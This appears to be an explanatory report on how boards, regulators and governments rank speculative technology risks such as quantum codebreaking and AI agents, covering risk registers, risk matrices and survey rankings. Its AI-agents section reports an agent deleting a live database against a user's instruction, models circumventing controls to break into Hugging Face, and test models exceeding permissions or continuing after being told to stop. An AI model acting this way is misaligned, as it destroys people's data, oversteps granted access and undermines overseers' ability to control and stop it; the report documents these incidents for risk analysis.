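# How institutions rank speculative technology risks when the timing is unknown

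## What are institutions ranking, and why does uncertain timing make it hard?

Technology risk triage means deciding which technological threats an institution will deal with first when it cannot deal with all of them. Most of these decisions fall to a risk committee, the group within a board, ministry or regulator that chooses which risks to watch and which to pay to reduce. The committee usually works from a risk register, a written list that gives each risk a likelihood, an impact and, as a rule, a named owner. A typical register includes both things that go wrong every week and things that have never happened, for which the committee has no past losses to consult.

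Suppose a bank's committee has one budget for the coming year and three risks to address. Criminals are already exploiting a flaw in the bank's remote-access software. Two departments have begun to give AI agents, systems that act on their own through other software, access to live accounts. A quantum computer able to break the bank's encryption may exist in fifteen years, or sooner, or never, but replacing the encryption could take much of a decade. The three risks compete for the same money and often for the same few engineers. Ranking the software flaw against another flaw is routine, but ranking it against the quantum computer is much harder, because the flaw is causing losses this month and the quantum computer poses some chance of a larger loss at an unknown date.

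### Who decides, and what they have to give

Company boards now consider these threats together. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *On the 2026 Board Agenda* groups cybersecurity, extreme weather, generative AI, AI agents and quantum computing as continuing challenges. The main thing a board can give them is meeting time. Corporate Board Member's *Boards Are Spending More Time On Risk* reports a 2026 survey of nearly 150 directors of US public companies. Of those directors, 60% said their board had increased the time it spends on risk oversight over the past two years, but only 22% said it had made more use of scenario planning. A separate study by the same magazine and the Long-Term Stock Exchange found that boards spend 36% of meeting time on operational and financial performance and 25% on strategy and long-term positioning, and that 19% plan scenarios more than five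 years out. So roughly four in five boards don't plan scenarios far enough ahead to include a threat fifteen years away. Directors do seem to want a longer view. NACD's *2026 Public Company Board Practices and Oversight Survey*, from the US association of corporate directors, found that they want risk reports that look ahead to emerging trends.

Insurers have to price the risk. Under the US Terrorism Risk Insurance Act, they must evaluate attacks that have never happened and assign projected losses to property, liability and workers' compensation policies. *Dark Speculation* (2025), a paper on AI risk analysis, treats this practice as a precedent for AI. Financial regulators look for failures that would hit many firms together. The Financial Stability Board, which monitors the global financial system, found in 2025 that a handful of companies supply the chips, cloud services and pretrained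 models behind generative AI, so one outage could reach many institutions at once (cited by Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026, in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026*, a report for the World Internet Conference).

National governments have the power to compel, but they are short of staff and money. Qiao and colleagues start their discussion of priorities by noting that governance resources and public attention are limited. Their assessment of 24 countries found that fewer than 30% had stable arrangements for basic tasks such as reporting AI incidents and near misses.

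Governments can use deadlines to set priorities where they have the power to compel action. In June 2026 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, CISA (2026), ordered federal agencies to repair high-risk software flaws quickly and put off lower-risk ones. CyberScoop reports that agencies have three days to fix any flaw that meets all four of the order's criteria, and must then check whether intruders have already used it. Paubox, an email security company, cites a CISA analysis of one large agency in which 1% of flaws required a fix within three days and 60% could wait for the next system upgrade. These figures are secondhand and cover only one agency, but they illustrate how triage can limit urgent work to a small share of flaws.

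CISA's method works because the flaws resemble one another and defenders can observe attackers using them. Neither condition holds for a machine that nobody has built. The urgent work also never ends, so it never frees up staff for the distant work. According to Paubox, organizations in 2025 fully repaired only 26% of the flaws on CISA's list of known exploited flaws, down from 38% the year before.

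### Public-key cryptography and the machine that would break it

There are two main kinds of encryption. Symmetric encryption suits stored data and bulk traffic, but both parties need the same secret key, and two strangers on the internet need a way to agree on one. Public-key cryptography provides this. Each party has a public key that anyone may see and a private key that only the owner holds. Anyone can use the public key to encrypt a message that only the private key can decrypt. The owner can also use the private key to digitally sign a document or a software update, and anyone can check the signature with the public key. When a browser opens a secure website, it typically uses public-key methods to verify the site and agree on a temporary shared key, then switches to symmetric encryption for the traffic.

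*Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (Paoletto, 2026) lists bank logins, calls, Wi-Fi networks, cars and electrical grids among the things cryptography protects. *Securing Cryptography in the Age of Quantum Computing and AI* (Mothukuri and Parizi, 2026) puts the financial transactions that depend on it at well over $10 trillion a day. That figure measures exposure. Nobody expects a broken cipher to cost that much, and converting exposure into a plausible loss is one of a committee's harder tasks.

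The protection comes from arithmetic that is easy in one direction and very hard in the other. RSA, the best-known public-key system, starts from two large prime numbers and publishes their product. A computer can multiply the primes almost instantly, but no published method can feasibly recover them from a 2,048-bit product (617 digits) on ordinary computers. Elliptic-curve cryptography, the main alternative, relies on a different problem and provides similar strength with much shorter keys.

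In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor found a way for a quantum computer to undo both. His method turns factoring into a search for a repeating pattern. To factor 15, for example, one can take successive powers of a number such as 7 and keep only the remainders after dividing by 15. The remainders run 7, 4, 13, 1 and then repeat, so the pattern has length four. The remainder halfway through is 4, and its neighbors, 3 and 5, are the factors of 15. Larger numbers need one more easy step, and sometimes a second try with a different starting number. For a 617-digit number, the pattern is far too long for an ordinary computer to step through. A quantum computer can hold all the powers in one combined state and use interference, the way waves reinforce or cancel each other, to find the pattern's length.

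NIST (2024), the US standards agency, describes a quantum computer as sifting through a vast number of potential solutions very quickly. This common shorthand is a little misleading, because the speed comes from exploiting a pattern in the problem, and symmetric ciphers have no such pattern. The best general quantum attack on AES, the standard symmetric cipher, cuts the effective strength of a 128-bit key to 64 bits, according to Mothukuri and Parizi, and a longer key restores the margin. They put the remaining strength of RSA and elliptic curves against quantum attack at zero.

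A quantum computer large and reliable enough to do this is called a cryptographically relevant quantum computer, or CRQC. Surveys usually specify one that can break RSA-2048 within 24 hours. In 2025 Google's *Tracking the Cost of Quantum Factoring* estimated that a machine with one million noisy qubits could break RSA-2048 in a week. Qubits are the quantum counterpart of bits, and noisy ones make errors that the machine must keep correcting. Machines with suitable error rates had 100 to 1,000 qubits at the time. Google's hypothetical machine would be too slow to meet the 24-hour definition, so two people can disagree about when a CRQC will arrive because they have different machines in mind.

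The replacement, post-quantum cryptography, already exists. It runs on ordinary computers but relies on mathematical problems that, as far as anyone knows, neither ordinary nor quantum computers can solve efficiently. NIST published three finished standards on August 13, 2024, after an eight-year selection process that began with 82 candidate algorithms from 25 countries. ML-KEM lets two parties agree on a secret key. ML-DSA provides digital signatures, and SLH-DSA is a backup signature method that uses different mathematics in case ML-DSA fails.

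A published standard can take a long time to put into use. Dustin Moody, who leads the project at NIST, urged administrators to start at once because full integration would take time. According to Google, signature keys are stored in many places and usually stay in use for years, and manufacturers fix some of them permanently in hardware. An institution has to find every such key, and every supplier that depends on one, before it can replace the keys.

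In December 2026 a second threat to today's encryption emerged, one that does not depend on a quantum computer. In a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) announced that researchers at the two AI companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics of some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The NSA, the US codemaking and codebreaking agency, and two other federal bodies judged that the advances posed no "immediate and widespread threat" to that cryptography. NIST (2026) assessed the findings and remained confident in its post-quantum standards. The remedy is therefore the post-quantum cryptography that institutions were already supposed to be installing against quantum computers.

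### What an AI agent is, and how one goes wrong

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to carry out multi-step tasks with limited human direction. Typically, a person sets a goal and the underlying model picks an action, such as running a command, querying a database or sending a message. The software carries out the action and returns the result, which the model uses to pick the next one. The organization that deploys the agent decides which tools and accounts it can reach. A person may catch a chatbot's bad answer before acting on it, but an agent's mistake can be an action it has already taken, and later steps may build on it.

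Qiao and colleagues describe a July 2025 case in which an agent on an online coding platform deleted a company's live business database, although the user had asked it to pause changes. No attacker was involved, and the damage depended as much on the agent's permissions as on its error. The platform afterward separated development databases from live ones.

A more serious incident followed a year later, when OpenAI models "inadvertently hacked" Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). "Inadvertently" describes the company better than the software, since Qiao and colleagues describe the incident as a model circumventing its controls and affecting real infrastructure. Anthropic's models also reached outside systems, because someone had misconfigured the test environment.

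Criminals can also use agents to attack a target. For other risks, the evidence still comes mainly from tests in which some models exceeded their permissions or kept going after a human told them to stop. A register with one line for "AI agents" lumps together a deleted database, an attack by criminals and a system that resists shutdown. These differ so much in likelihood and damage that a single score for all of them means very little.

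### Whether, when and how bad

A committee that calls a threat uncertain may mean that it does not know whether the threat will happen, when it will happen, or how much harm it will do. People often confuse these kinds of uncertainty, and the bank's three problems show why they should be kept separate.

With the exploited flaw, the first two are settled because attackers are using it now, but how far they have got is still unknown. The effects of a quantum computer are unusually well understood for something that does not exist. Cryptographers can name the algorithms it would break, the ones that would survive and the replacements to install, but they cannot say when it will be built, or whether it will be. AI agents are here and already do harm, but the scale of that harm is unclear. The count that Qiao and colleagues take from the OECD, the club of mostly rich countries, rose from about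 2,700 AI incidents and hazards in 2024 to about 4,600 in 2025. But it is a count of media reports, and the report warns that growth in the records does not equal growth in the incidents.

*The Goldilocks zone of governing technology* (2025), a paper on quantum regulation, separates aleatoric uncertainty, which is randomness that no amount of study removes, from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from the limits of present knowledge. The distinction matters to a committee deciding whether to wait, because waiting helps only if the committee can learn something in the meantime. On AI, it may not learn anything useful soon enough. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) argues that waiting for experts to agree is not viable, because they may go on disagreeing until events settle the question.

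Economists have long distinguished risks with known odds from events whose odds nobody can state. *Dark Speculation* argues that frontier AI poses a worse difficulty, because nobody can even list all the possible events. Cryptography offers a recent example. Earlier in 2026, Mothukuri and Parizi concluded that large language models fail comprehensively at breaking modern encryption algorithms, and that larger models would not overcome this because the causes are architectural. By December, two companies' models had found weaknesses in the mathematics of cryptography. A committee that relied on Mothukuri and Parizi's review would have left this risk off its register.

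Uncertain timing makes ranking hard even when the list of threats is complete and the odds are known. Suppose two threats each have a 30% chance of ever arriving, spread evenly at one percentage point per year from 2030 to 2059. Either would cause the institution the same loss if it arrived before defenses were ready, and either would give a clear warning two years ahead. The only difference is that defenses against the first take one year to build and defenses against the second take ten.

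The committee can safely wait for the warning before it starts work on the one-year threat. It will finish with a year to spare, and in the 70% of cases where the threat never comes it will have spent nothing. If it also waits for the warning on the ten-year threat, it will start two years before the threat arrives and finish eight years after, so the chance of being unprepared is the full 30%. If it starts in January 2027 instead, it will finish at the end of 2036 and be unprepared only if the threat arrives between 2030 and 2036, which is a 7% chance. Whether that 23-point reduction justifies starting early depends on what the work costs and how large the loss would be, and in 70% of cases the committee will have bought a defense it never needed. A register would list both threats at 30%, which doesn't show that the committee can safely wait on the one-year threat.

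Qiao and colleagues account for this by treating the time left for effective intervention as part of urgency, along with the harm already occurring and the speed at which it spreads. Mosca's inequality does the same for cryptography. It compares the sum of the time data must stay secret and the time a migration takes with the time until the encryption fails.

The example depends heavily on its two years of warning. Both threats could wait if there were twelve years of warning, but with none, even the one-year defense would have to start early. Nobody knows how much notice a CRQC would give, and a government that built one would have strong reason to keep it secret. The December 2026 findings did come with a warning, but Anthropic and OpenAI named no algorithms and withheld their methods and the dates of discovery. A bank's risk committee reading the statement that week could learn that some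 widely used cryptography was weaker than it had believed, but could not find out whether the bank's own cryptography was affected.

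## How do risk registers and surveys turn a speculative threat into a rank?

Institutions commonly rank the threats on a risk register by plotting likelihood against impact on a grid called a risk matrix. The UK's National Risk Register is a useful case because the government publishes the scales behind its grid. The register is the public version of the classified National Security Risk Assessment, which ministries and local emergency planners use. The UK government published the *National Risk Register 2026* (2026) on July 14. It covers 87 separate risks and eight linked scenarios, according to *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026).

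### How a threat gets a place on the UK grid

A department or agency first has to propose the threat and supply evidence for it. An internal method paper for an earlier edition, published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), sets out the entry rules. A threat had to be credible within two years, which generally meant evidence of at least a 1-in-100,000 chance in the coming year. For a deliberate attack, evidence of intent, capability and the country's vulnerability was enough. A cross-government steering group then asked whether the threat had consequences that no other entry covered, or was much more likely than entries with similar consequences.

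The steering group put threats that fell short under review, and one reason was too little evidence to assess them. Speculative technologies are weakest on evidence. Expert estimates would put the likelihood of a codebreaking quantum computer (CRQC) far above one in 100,000, but officials could still have set it aside because the evidence is mostly opinion, or because an ordinary cyberattack would cause similar disruption and is more likely. The government is selective because it wants a manageable set of scenarios that represent the wider range, so that planners can prepare for consequences that many threats share, such as mass casualties or a loss of power.

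Once a threat is on the register, the department responsible for it writes a reasonable worst-case scenario, which is the worst version that officials consider plausible after discarding the highly unlikely extremes. Every later number describes only that scenario, so a poor choice of scenario makes them all unreliable. In a House of Lords debate in January 2023 (Parallel Parliament, 2023), the chair of a committee on extreme risks recalled officials saying that a coronavirus pandemic might kill up to 100 people. About 211,000 had died by the time of the debate. The government had planned for influenza instead, assuming that a flu plan would also work for other airborne diseases.

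Departments then score the scenario's likelihood. For accidents and natural hazards, they use records, models and expert judgment to estimate the chance that the scenario will happen at least once within five years. For attacks, they estimate the chance over two years, weighing the attackers' intent and capability against the target's vulnerability. They convert the resulting percentage to a score from 1 to 5.

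The impact score covers seven kinds of harm: to human welfare, essential services, the economy, the environment, security, international relations and public behavior. Officials score each from 0 to 5 and combine the results, with the most severe consequences driving the total. The UK government's *National Risk Register* (2025) gives these bands:

| Score | Chance within the period | Deaths | Economic cost |
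|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 0.2% | 1–8 | Millions of pounds |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | 9–40 | Tens of millions |
| 3 | 1–5% | 41–200 | Hundreds of millions |
| 4 | 5–25% | 201–1,000 | Billions |
| 5 | Over 25% | Over 1,000 | Tens of billions |

Each likelihood band is about five times as high as the one below it, so very rare and fairly common events fit on the same grid. But the top band of each scale has no upper limit. On the deaths indicator, a disaster that kills 1,100 people and an epidemic that kills 200,000 both score 5. The grid therefore can't show a concern that a technology's worst case would be hundreds of times worse than any flood.

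Outside experts then challenge the scores, and the government plots each risk on a grid as a dot, with lines that show the uncertainty. For the most sensitive risks, it publishes only the average position of a group. The 2026 register rates a pandemic at likelihood 4 and impact 5, for a scenario in which up to half the population falls ill. Under the earlier method paper, a risk in the red part of the grid would probably get its own plan, while planners would cover most others with generic preparations.

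### The period changes the score

The UK has changed the period over which it assesses risks several times. Its original national security assessment looked 20 years ahead and sorted threats into three tiers, according to the UK government's *Fact Sheet 2*. By 2019, departments were judging likelihood over a single year. They now use two years for malicious risks because, the government says, these can change much more quickly than other risks.

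The Royal Academy of Engineering's *Building resilience*, which reviewed the 2019 method at the government's request, warns that a short assessment period may leave too little time to build any strategic defense, and that over a long one it can become unclear who is responsible for acting. Lord Rees told the Lords that two years was not enough for threats that may be rising year on year, such as engineered pandemics and massive cyberattacks, and suggested planning perhaps 20 years ahead (Parallel Parliament, *Preparing for Extreme Risks (RARPC Report) Debate*, 2023).

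Using two time periods on one grid also makes neighboring dots harder to compare. A terrorist attack with a 6% chance in two years and an industrial accident with a 6% chance in five years both score 4, although the attack has roughly a 3% chance in any one year and the accident about 1.2%.

Quantum cryptanalysis shows how much the assessment period can affect a threat's score. A curve fitted to a 2025 survey of quantum experts gives a cryptographically relevant quantum computer (CRQC) roughly a 2 to 7% chance of arriving within two years and a 28 to 49% chance within ten. On the UK likelihood bands, the threat scores 3 or 4 over two years and 5, the highest score, over ten, even though both estimates come from the same survey.

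A government that treated codebreaking by a hostile state as a malicious risk would score it over the two-year period. That period suits a terrorist cell that can form and act within months, but it is too short for a quantum computer capable of breaking current encryption, because a high score would come too late to start replacing the encryption.

Extending the register to ten years on the present scale would put many unlike threats in the top band, because anything with a steady 3% chance per year passes 25% in that time. The Academy's reviewers advised the government to stop using likelihood as the main basis for setting priorities, since nobody can estimate it with confidence for all risks, and to try a grid that plots impact against preparedness. On such a grid, a threat with severe consequences and no defense in place would stand out even if its date were unknown. The government adopted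 many of the Academy's recommendations, but the 2026 register still plots impact against likelihood.

### Why the UK took slow-building risks out of the register

The government calls a risk acute if it is a distinct event that needs an emergency response, such as a flood or a terrorist attack. It calls a risk chronic if it weakens the country over years, such as climate change or antimicrobial resistance. The earlier method put both kinds on the same grid, so a department responsible for a chronic risk had to write its scenario as an increase over a set period. The scenario for modern slavery, for instance, was a rise in modern slavery.

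The Academy's reviewers found that this worked poorly because it is hard to define a reasonable worst case for something that is not an event, and hard to put a number on its impact. They recommended a separate but linked process for chronic risks. These risks last appeared in the public register in 2020, and in July 2025 the UK government published a new document for them, the *Chronic Risks Analysis*. It covers 26 risks, including the effects of AI, but has no entry for quantum computing.

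Officials stopped scoring the probability of these chronic risks because they are lasting and spread through many systems. It makes little sense, for example, to ask for the chance that AI will affect employment within five years when it is already doing so. Instead, the Cabinet Office and the Government Office for Science reviewed the literature, ran workshops on possible futures, and mapped how each chronic risk might worsen other risks. For AI, they suggest that open models could soon help less skilled attackers and that countries might later enter an AI arms race. They give neither a percentage nor an impact score. This avoids inventing numbers, but it also means that a minister cannot find AI on the same list as floods and power cuts.

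AI could cause sudden harm as well as gradual harm. In February 2026 the Cabinet Office received a parliamentary question on whether the next register would include scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system. The minister, Dan Jarvis, gave no commitment. In his reply, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), he noted that the register already refers to AI as a chronic risk and that the science ministry keeps its own AI risk register. The July guide again lists AI as chronic. Yet when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face that month, the break-in met the government's definition of an acute risk, a distinct event that calls for an urgent response. Sorting by technology puts sudden and gradual harms from AI in the same document. The government has partly corrected this by requiring the owner of every acute risk to show how AI and other chronic risks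 could make it worse.

### What a survey rank measures

Surveys produce a rank with far less work than risk registers do. In one common design, respondents pick the few risks that worry them most, and the organizers rank each risk by the share of people who chose it. The insurer Allianz does this for its annual Risk Barometer, in which business respondents name up to three risks. For its Global Risks Report, the World Economic Forum instead asks experts to rate the likely severity of about thirty risks from 1 to 7, once over two years and once over ten. It then ranks the risks by average score for each period. Professional bodies poll their members in similar ways. For the Institute of Risk Management's *Risk Trends Report*, more than 350 practitioners considered the year ahead and then, looking five years out, predicted what would have the greatest impact on their industry.

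These answers measure concern, which can differ widely from probability. Suppose that 100 directors each choose three risks, and all of them consider quantum cryptanalysis the fourth most serious. It gets no votes and comes last. A risk that ten directors put in their top three and the other ninety dismiss gets 10% and ranks above it. Limiting each director to three choices therefore lowers the rank of a threat that everyone takes fairly seriously but nobody puts in their top three, which may happen with slow threats.

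Severity ratings avoid this, but they leave each respondent to decide how to account for likelihood. One expert might give a CRQC a 6 because broken encryption would be disastrous, while another might give it a 2 because it probably won't exist in time. The average of 4 reflects neither opinion, and the two experts may agree completely on both likelihood and impact. A risk register would show that agreement because it scores the two separately.

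Survey rankings are also relative, so a threat can drop three places in a year even though people worry about it more than before, if a war or a banking crisis has worried them even more. A threat that the organizers left off the list can't rank. A committee can still learn from the results, for example, whether its peers are watching a risk it has ignored. It should be more careful about treating a high rank as a forecast or a low rank as a reason to wait. Unlike a register with one period for each risk, the Forum's two columns let a reader see which threats rank higher when respondents look further ahead.

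### How a matrix can put the smaller risk on top

The UK's bands are a version of the risk matrix, a tool that has drawn criticism for almost two decades. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, Cox (2008) calculated that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, in some cases less than 10%. Many pairs land in the same cell even though one risk is far larger. Cox also showed that a matrix can give the higher rating to the smaller risk.

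*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) retells an example from Cox that applies a US military standard to two fuel leaks. The first leak spills an ounce five times an hour, and the second spills ten pounds once a week. Both arguably count as frequent, but an ounce is a negligible spill and ten pounds is at least a marginal one, so the standard rates the first leak a medium risk and the second a high risk. Over a week, the first leak loses 840 ounces, or 52.5 pounds, more than five times as much as the second.

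The same thing can happen on the UK scales. If impact is judged by deaths alone, a 6% chance of an event that kills 210 people and a 24% chance of one that kills 190 both score 4 for likelihood. The first scores 4 for impact and the second scores 3, so the first ranks higher on the grid, even though it has about 13 expected deaths and the second has about 46. A difference of 20 lives could hardly justify ranking the first higher, though a government may reasonably worry more about very large disasters than expected deaths would suggest.

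Cox's most serious criticism is that a risk matrix can rank hazards in the wrong order when the more severe ones are rarer. Suppose frequency and severity are each scored from 0 to 1, with 0.5 dividing low from high, and the two scores for every hazard add up to 0.75. A hazard with frequency 0.40 and severity 0.35 is low on both, so the matrix rates it low. A hazard with frequency 0.70 and severity 0.05 is high on one, so the matrix rates it medium. But the product of frequency and severity is 0.14 for the first hazard and 0.035 for the second. In this setup every medium risk is smaller than every low one, so a committee comparing a low risk with a medium one would pick the larger more often by tossing a coin than by using the matrix.

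How often that happens in practice is less clear. *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?* (Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu, 2015) tested a matrix on 12 infections that can pass through donated blood, using Canadian data from 1987 to 1996. Severity and frequency had the strong negative relationship that Cox warned about, with a correlation of −0.81. The matrix still put the infections in the right order by category, though its low category held risks that differed a thousandfold. It ranked risks in the wrong order only when the researchers added four artificial data points consistent with the pattern. They concluded that matrices should inform decisions but not drive them. Twelve infections are a small sample, and none reached the high categories, where a national register would place its worst threats.

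People who use matrices tend to concede much of this and defend them on other grounds. Julian Talbot (2018), a risk practitioner, argues that a matrix keeps a workshop on track and starts a discussion that is sometimes more valuable than the rating. The UK government similarly defends its own grid as a way to compare unlike risks on one page and help people plan. These are good reasons to draw a matrix in a meeting but weaker reasons to allocate a budget by it, and Cox warns in his abstract that a matrix's categories cannot support effective allocation.

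Krisper would replace matrices with simulation. An analyst would estimate a plausible range for each input, simulate thousands of outcomes, and draw a curve showing the chance of losing more than any given sum. For a CRQC, the analyst could use the whole range of 2 to 7% instead of having to choose between a 3 and a 4. The inputs would still involve guesswork, and Krisper accepts that a missing factor is hard to detect under either approach. The analyst would also still need to specify a time period, as with a matrix.

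### Which threats a committee notices in the first place

Somebody has to notice a threat before a committee can score it. The economist Herbert Simon argued in 1971 that "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention". On this view, adding fifty more speculative threats to a register leaves readers less time for each one, even if every entry is accurate.

The political scientists Bryan Jones and Frank Baumgartner built a theory of government on this limit. In *The Politics of Attention* (2005) they argue that a government can deal with only a few problems at a time and ignores signals about the rest. A neglected problem grows until something forces it onto the agenda, and the government then responds abruptly and often excessively. Their main evidence comes from decades of US federal budgets. Most yearly changes in program spending are tiny, a few are enormous, and moderate ones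 are rarer than they would be if officials adjusted spending smoothly as conditions changed, which would roughly produce a bell curve. With colleagues, they later found the same pattern in other countries' budgets.

The pattern fits Jones and Baumgartner's theory, but scarce attention is not the only possible cause. Disasters and wars come in bursts, and spending might follow them. Requiring several bodies to agree on a law also delays change and then lets it through all at once, and Jones and Baumgartner include this friction in their explanation. Budget data are better evidence that governments change spending abruptly than that they overreact, since a large increase may be the right size for a problem they had neglected.

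The UK register shows some of the same behavior. Departments may propose a new risk based on recent research, without waiting for a disaster. Yet according to the UK government's guide, the 2026 entry on digital resilience failure draws on the worldwide IT outage of July 2024, and the entry on cyberattacks against water systems reflects attacks already reported. The power-cut scenario now includes lessons from the 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal. The guide cites no such event for other additions, such as accidental damage to the gas network, so a risk can be added without one, although the case for a threat that has never happened has to rest on argument alone.

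A high rank may not be enough to prepare a country for a threat. The UK placed pandemics in the top tier of its national security risks for years before 2020, so neither a lack of attention nor a low rank can explain why it was unprepared for Covid-19. It had planned for an influenza pandemic.

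## Where do quantum cryptanalysis, AI agents and other threats come in the rankings?

Most business groups' risk rankings for 2026 placed AI near the top. Quantum cryptanalysis ranked near the bottom, or was not listed separately because the organizers had included it in a broader risk. One quarterly survey listed AI agents separately, but they fell out of its top five in the third quarter of 2026.

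### The main rankings

The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* draws on the widest range of people. Of the 1,302 people from business, universities, governments, international organizations and civil society who gave usable responses in August and September 2025, 1,105 rated the severity of at least one of 33 risks. The adverse outcomes of AI ranked 30th over two years and fifth over ten, the largest rise of any risk. The report groups quantum computing with biotechnology, geoengineering and brain-computer interfaces in a single entry, "frontier technologies", which ranked last over two years and 25th over ten.

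Companies rank AI much higher in the near term. In its latest Risk Barometer, Allianz (2026) found that 32% of respondents named AI, which moved it from tenth place to second, behind cyber risk. AI also entered *Top 10 op risks 2026* (2026) in fifth place. This is the trade publication Risk.net's annual poll on operational risks, meaning losses from failures of systems, staff or suppliers.

*Executive Perspectives on Top Risks and Opportunities*, by NC State and the consulting firm Protiviti, surveyed 1,540 directors and senior executives in September and October 2025. They rated 28 risks for the next two to three years, and new risks from implementing AI ranked sixth. Each also chose three of 12 broad themes for the next ten years. AI deployments came third, chosen by 39%, and quantum computing came 11th, chosen by 3%, ahead of only the decline of the US dollar.

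Internal auditors check whether a company's controls work and report to its board. ECIIA, the European confederation of internal audit institutes, surveyed 879 heads of internal audit in 15 countries for *Risk in Focus 2026* (2025), and they ranked cybersecurity first. According to the French institute's summary, IFACI's *Risk in Focus 2026*, a category that combines digital disruption, new technology and AI rose from fourth to third.

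Gartner (2026), a research and advisory firm, polls risk managers, auditors and senior executives every quarter about emerging risks, which it defines as highly uncertain risks whose effects most organizations have not yet substantially felt. Its surveys are the only ones in this group that list AI agents separately. *AI & Information Integrity Emerge as Top Enterprise Risks* (Marks, 2026) lists agents fourth for the first quarter of 2026. They rose to third in the second quarter, when Gartner (2026) polled 316 people. *Companies going all in on AI could see their strategy backfire* (Pogorelec, 2026), an article on the security news site Help Net Security, does not include them in the top five it gives for the third quarter.

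In the table, a dash means that the published results give no separate place.

| Ranking | Who answered | Period | AI | AI agents | Quantum | Cyber risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World Economic Forum 2026 | 1,105 experts and leaders | 2 years | 30th of 33 | — | 33rd, within frontier technologies | 6th |
| World Economic Forum 2026 | The same people | 10 years | 5th of 33 | — | 25th, within frontier technologies | 8th |
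| Allianz 2026 | Businesses (1,084 answered its AI questions) | Year ahead | 2nd | — | — | 1st |
| *Top 10 op risks 2026* | Operational risk poll | 2026 | 5th | — | — | 1st |
| NC State 2026 | 1,540 directors and executives | 2–3 years | 6th of 28 | — | Not offered | 1st |
| NC State 2026 | The same people | 10 years | 3rd of 12 | — | 11th of 12 | 2nd, as security and privacy |
| ECIIA 2026 | 879 heads of internal audit | Present | 3rd, with digital disruption | — | Inside cyber risk | 1st |
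| Gartner, first quarter 2026 | 337 risk leaders | Emerging | 1st and 5th | 4th | Outside top five | Outside top five |
| Gartner, second quarter 2026 | 316 risk leaders | Emerging | 1st, 4th and 5th | 3rd | Outside top five | 1st, as AI discovery of flaws |
| Gartner, third quarter 2026 | 308 risk leaders | Emerging | 1st, 3rd, 4th and 5th | Outside top five | Outside top five | 1st, as AI discovery of flaws |

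### What people mean when they rank AI

The AI column combines several different worries. Allianz's category covers implementation problems, legal liability and misinformation. The Forum's covers any negative consequence of AI for people, businesses, ecosystems or economies. Gartner splits AI into separate risks, so its surveys are the most informative about what worries respondents.

The top risk in Gartner's third-quarter list is that AI will help attackers find software flaws faster than companies can fix them. The other three AI entries are mostly business risks. Third is AI strategy miscalculation, which means spending on AI too aggressively, or on the wrong things, before the company is ready. Fourth is losing ground to competitors that use AI more effectively, as a Gartner analyst described it to Gibson (2026) in *Gartner warns of new AI-related risks*. Fifth is a shortage of staff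 who can work with AI.

A company could respond to the fourth of these worries by giving agents access to live accounts sooner, which would increase the danger of an agent deleting a database. A committee therefore can't tell from a high rank for "AI" whether its peers want to slow down or speed up. In a separate Gartner survey that Pogorelec cites, 64% of board members said organizations should take greater technology risk to deliver value to shareholders.

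Gartner describes the agent risk as the chance that an agent will act against a company's policies, goals, ethical principles or legal obligations. The risk left Gartner's top five in the same quarter that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so a committee that treated the list as a measure of danger would have relaxed about agents at the wrong time. The risk may have dropped out because Gartner stops counting a risk as "emerging" once most organizations have felt it. Or it may have come sixth, because two new AI entries joined the list at once.

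The Forum's respondents put AI 30th in their average severity ratings over two years, but it came eighth when each named the one risk most likely to cause a global crisis in 2026. About 52 of the 1,302 respondents, or 4%, named AI. This small group was alarmed enough to choose it over 32 other risks, while the remaining respondents gave it low scores that pulled down its average. Both ranks are correct, and readers need both to see how opinion divides.

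### Where quantum cryptanalysis is hiding

In surveys a few months apart, the share of respondents who chose the quantum threat to encryption ranged from 3% to 19%. NC State asked which themes a company will weigh most when it plans strategy and investment, and 3% chose this threat. Allianz asked which "black swan" or "perfect storm" scenarios, meaning rare and severe surprises, were most plausible in the next five years, and 19% chose a quantum breakthrough that makes current encryption obsolete. An executive could reasonably think the breakthrough plausible and still expect customers and competition to dominate the company's strategy, since replacing encryption is mostly a job for engineers.

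European internal auditors count the quantum threat as part of cybersecurity, which 82% of them named among their top five risks. They describe the threat as "rapidly approaching", and IFACI's summary quotes one warning that "there may no longer be sufficient time for an orderly migration". The summary also includes a forecast that quantum machines will be commercially available within three to five years, but a company can sell a quantum computer that is far too small to break RSA-2048.

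Counting quantum as a cyber risk is sensible for an auditor, because the people who would replace the encryption already work in security. But it means nobody can tell how much quantum contributes to the 82%. Cybersecurity would still come first if every auditor became twice as worried about quantum. The Chartered IIA's *Risk in Focus 2027*, from the auditors' institute for the UK and Ireland, identifies a similar problem with new regulations on digital resilience. Respondents may be counting these under the cyber and digital categories, which could hide how much regulatory pressure companies are under.

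The Forum's respondents ranked frontier technologies last among risks over a two-year horizon, and under 1% named them as the most likely global crisis of 2026. Its editors nonetheless gave quantum one of the report's six in-depth chapters, which the Forum describes as covering the risks to cryptography as well as economic and geopolitical rivalry. In *How can businesses navigate technology risks and opportunities in a competitive age?* (George, 2026), Andrew George, an executive at the insurance broker Marsh, a longstanding partner on the report, advises companies to begin moving to quantum-safe encryption.

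Australia is an exception. In a separate poll, the Forum asked more than 11,000 business leaders in 116 economies to pick the five biggest threats to their own country over the next two years, and Australian leaders put frontier technologies fourth. The category also includes biotechnology and geoengineering, so the result can't show that they were thinking of encryption.

### Engineered biology and space weather

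Other speculative threats are even harder to find in the rankings. A respondent who fears a deliberately designed virus could choose any of three of the Forum's 33 risks. "Biological, chemical or nuclear weapons or hazards", which includes accidents at biological laboratories, ranked 28th over two years and 20th over ten. "Infectious diseases", which includes the release of man-made pathogens, ranked 27th and 22nd. Frontier technologies, which include biotechnology, ranked 33rd and 25th.

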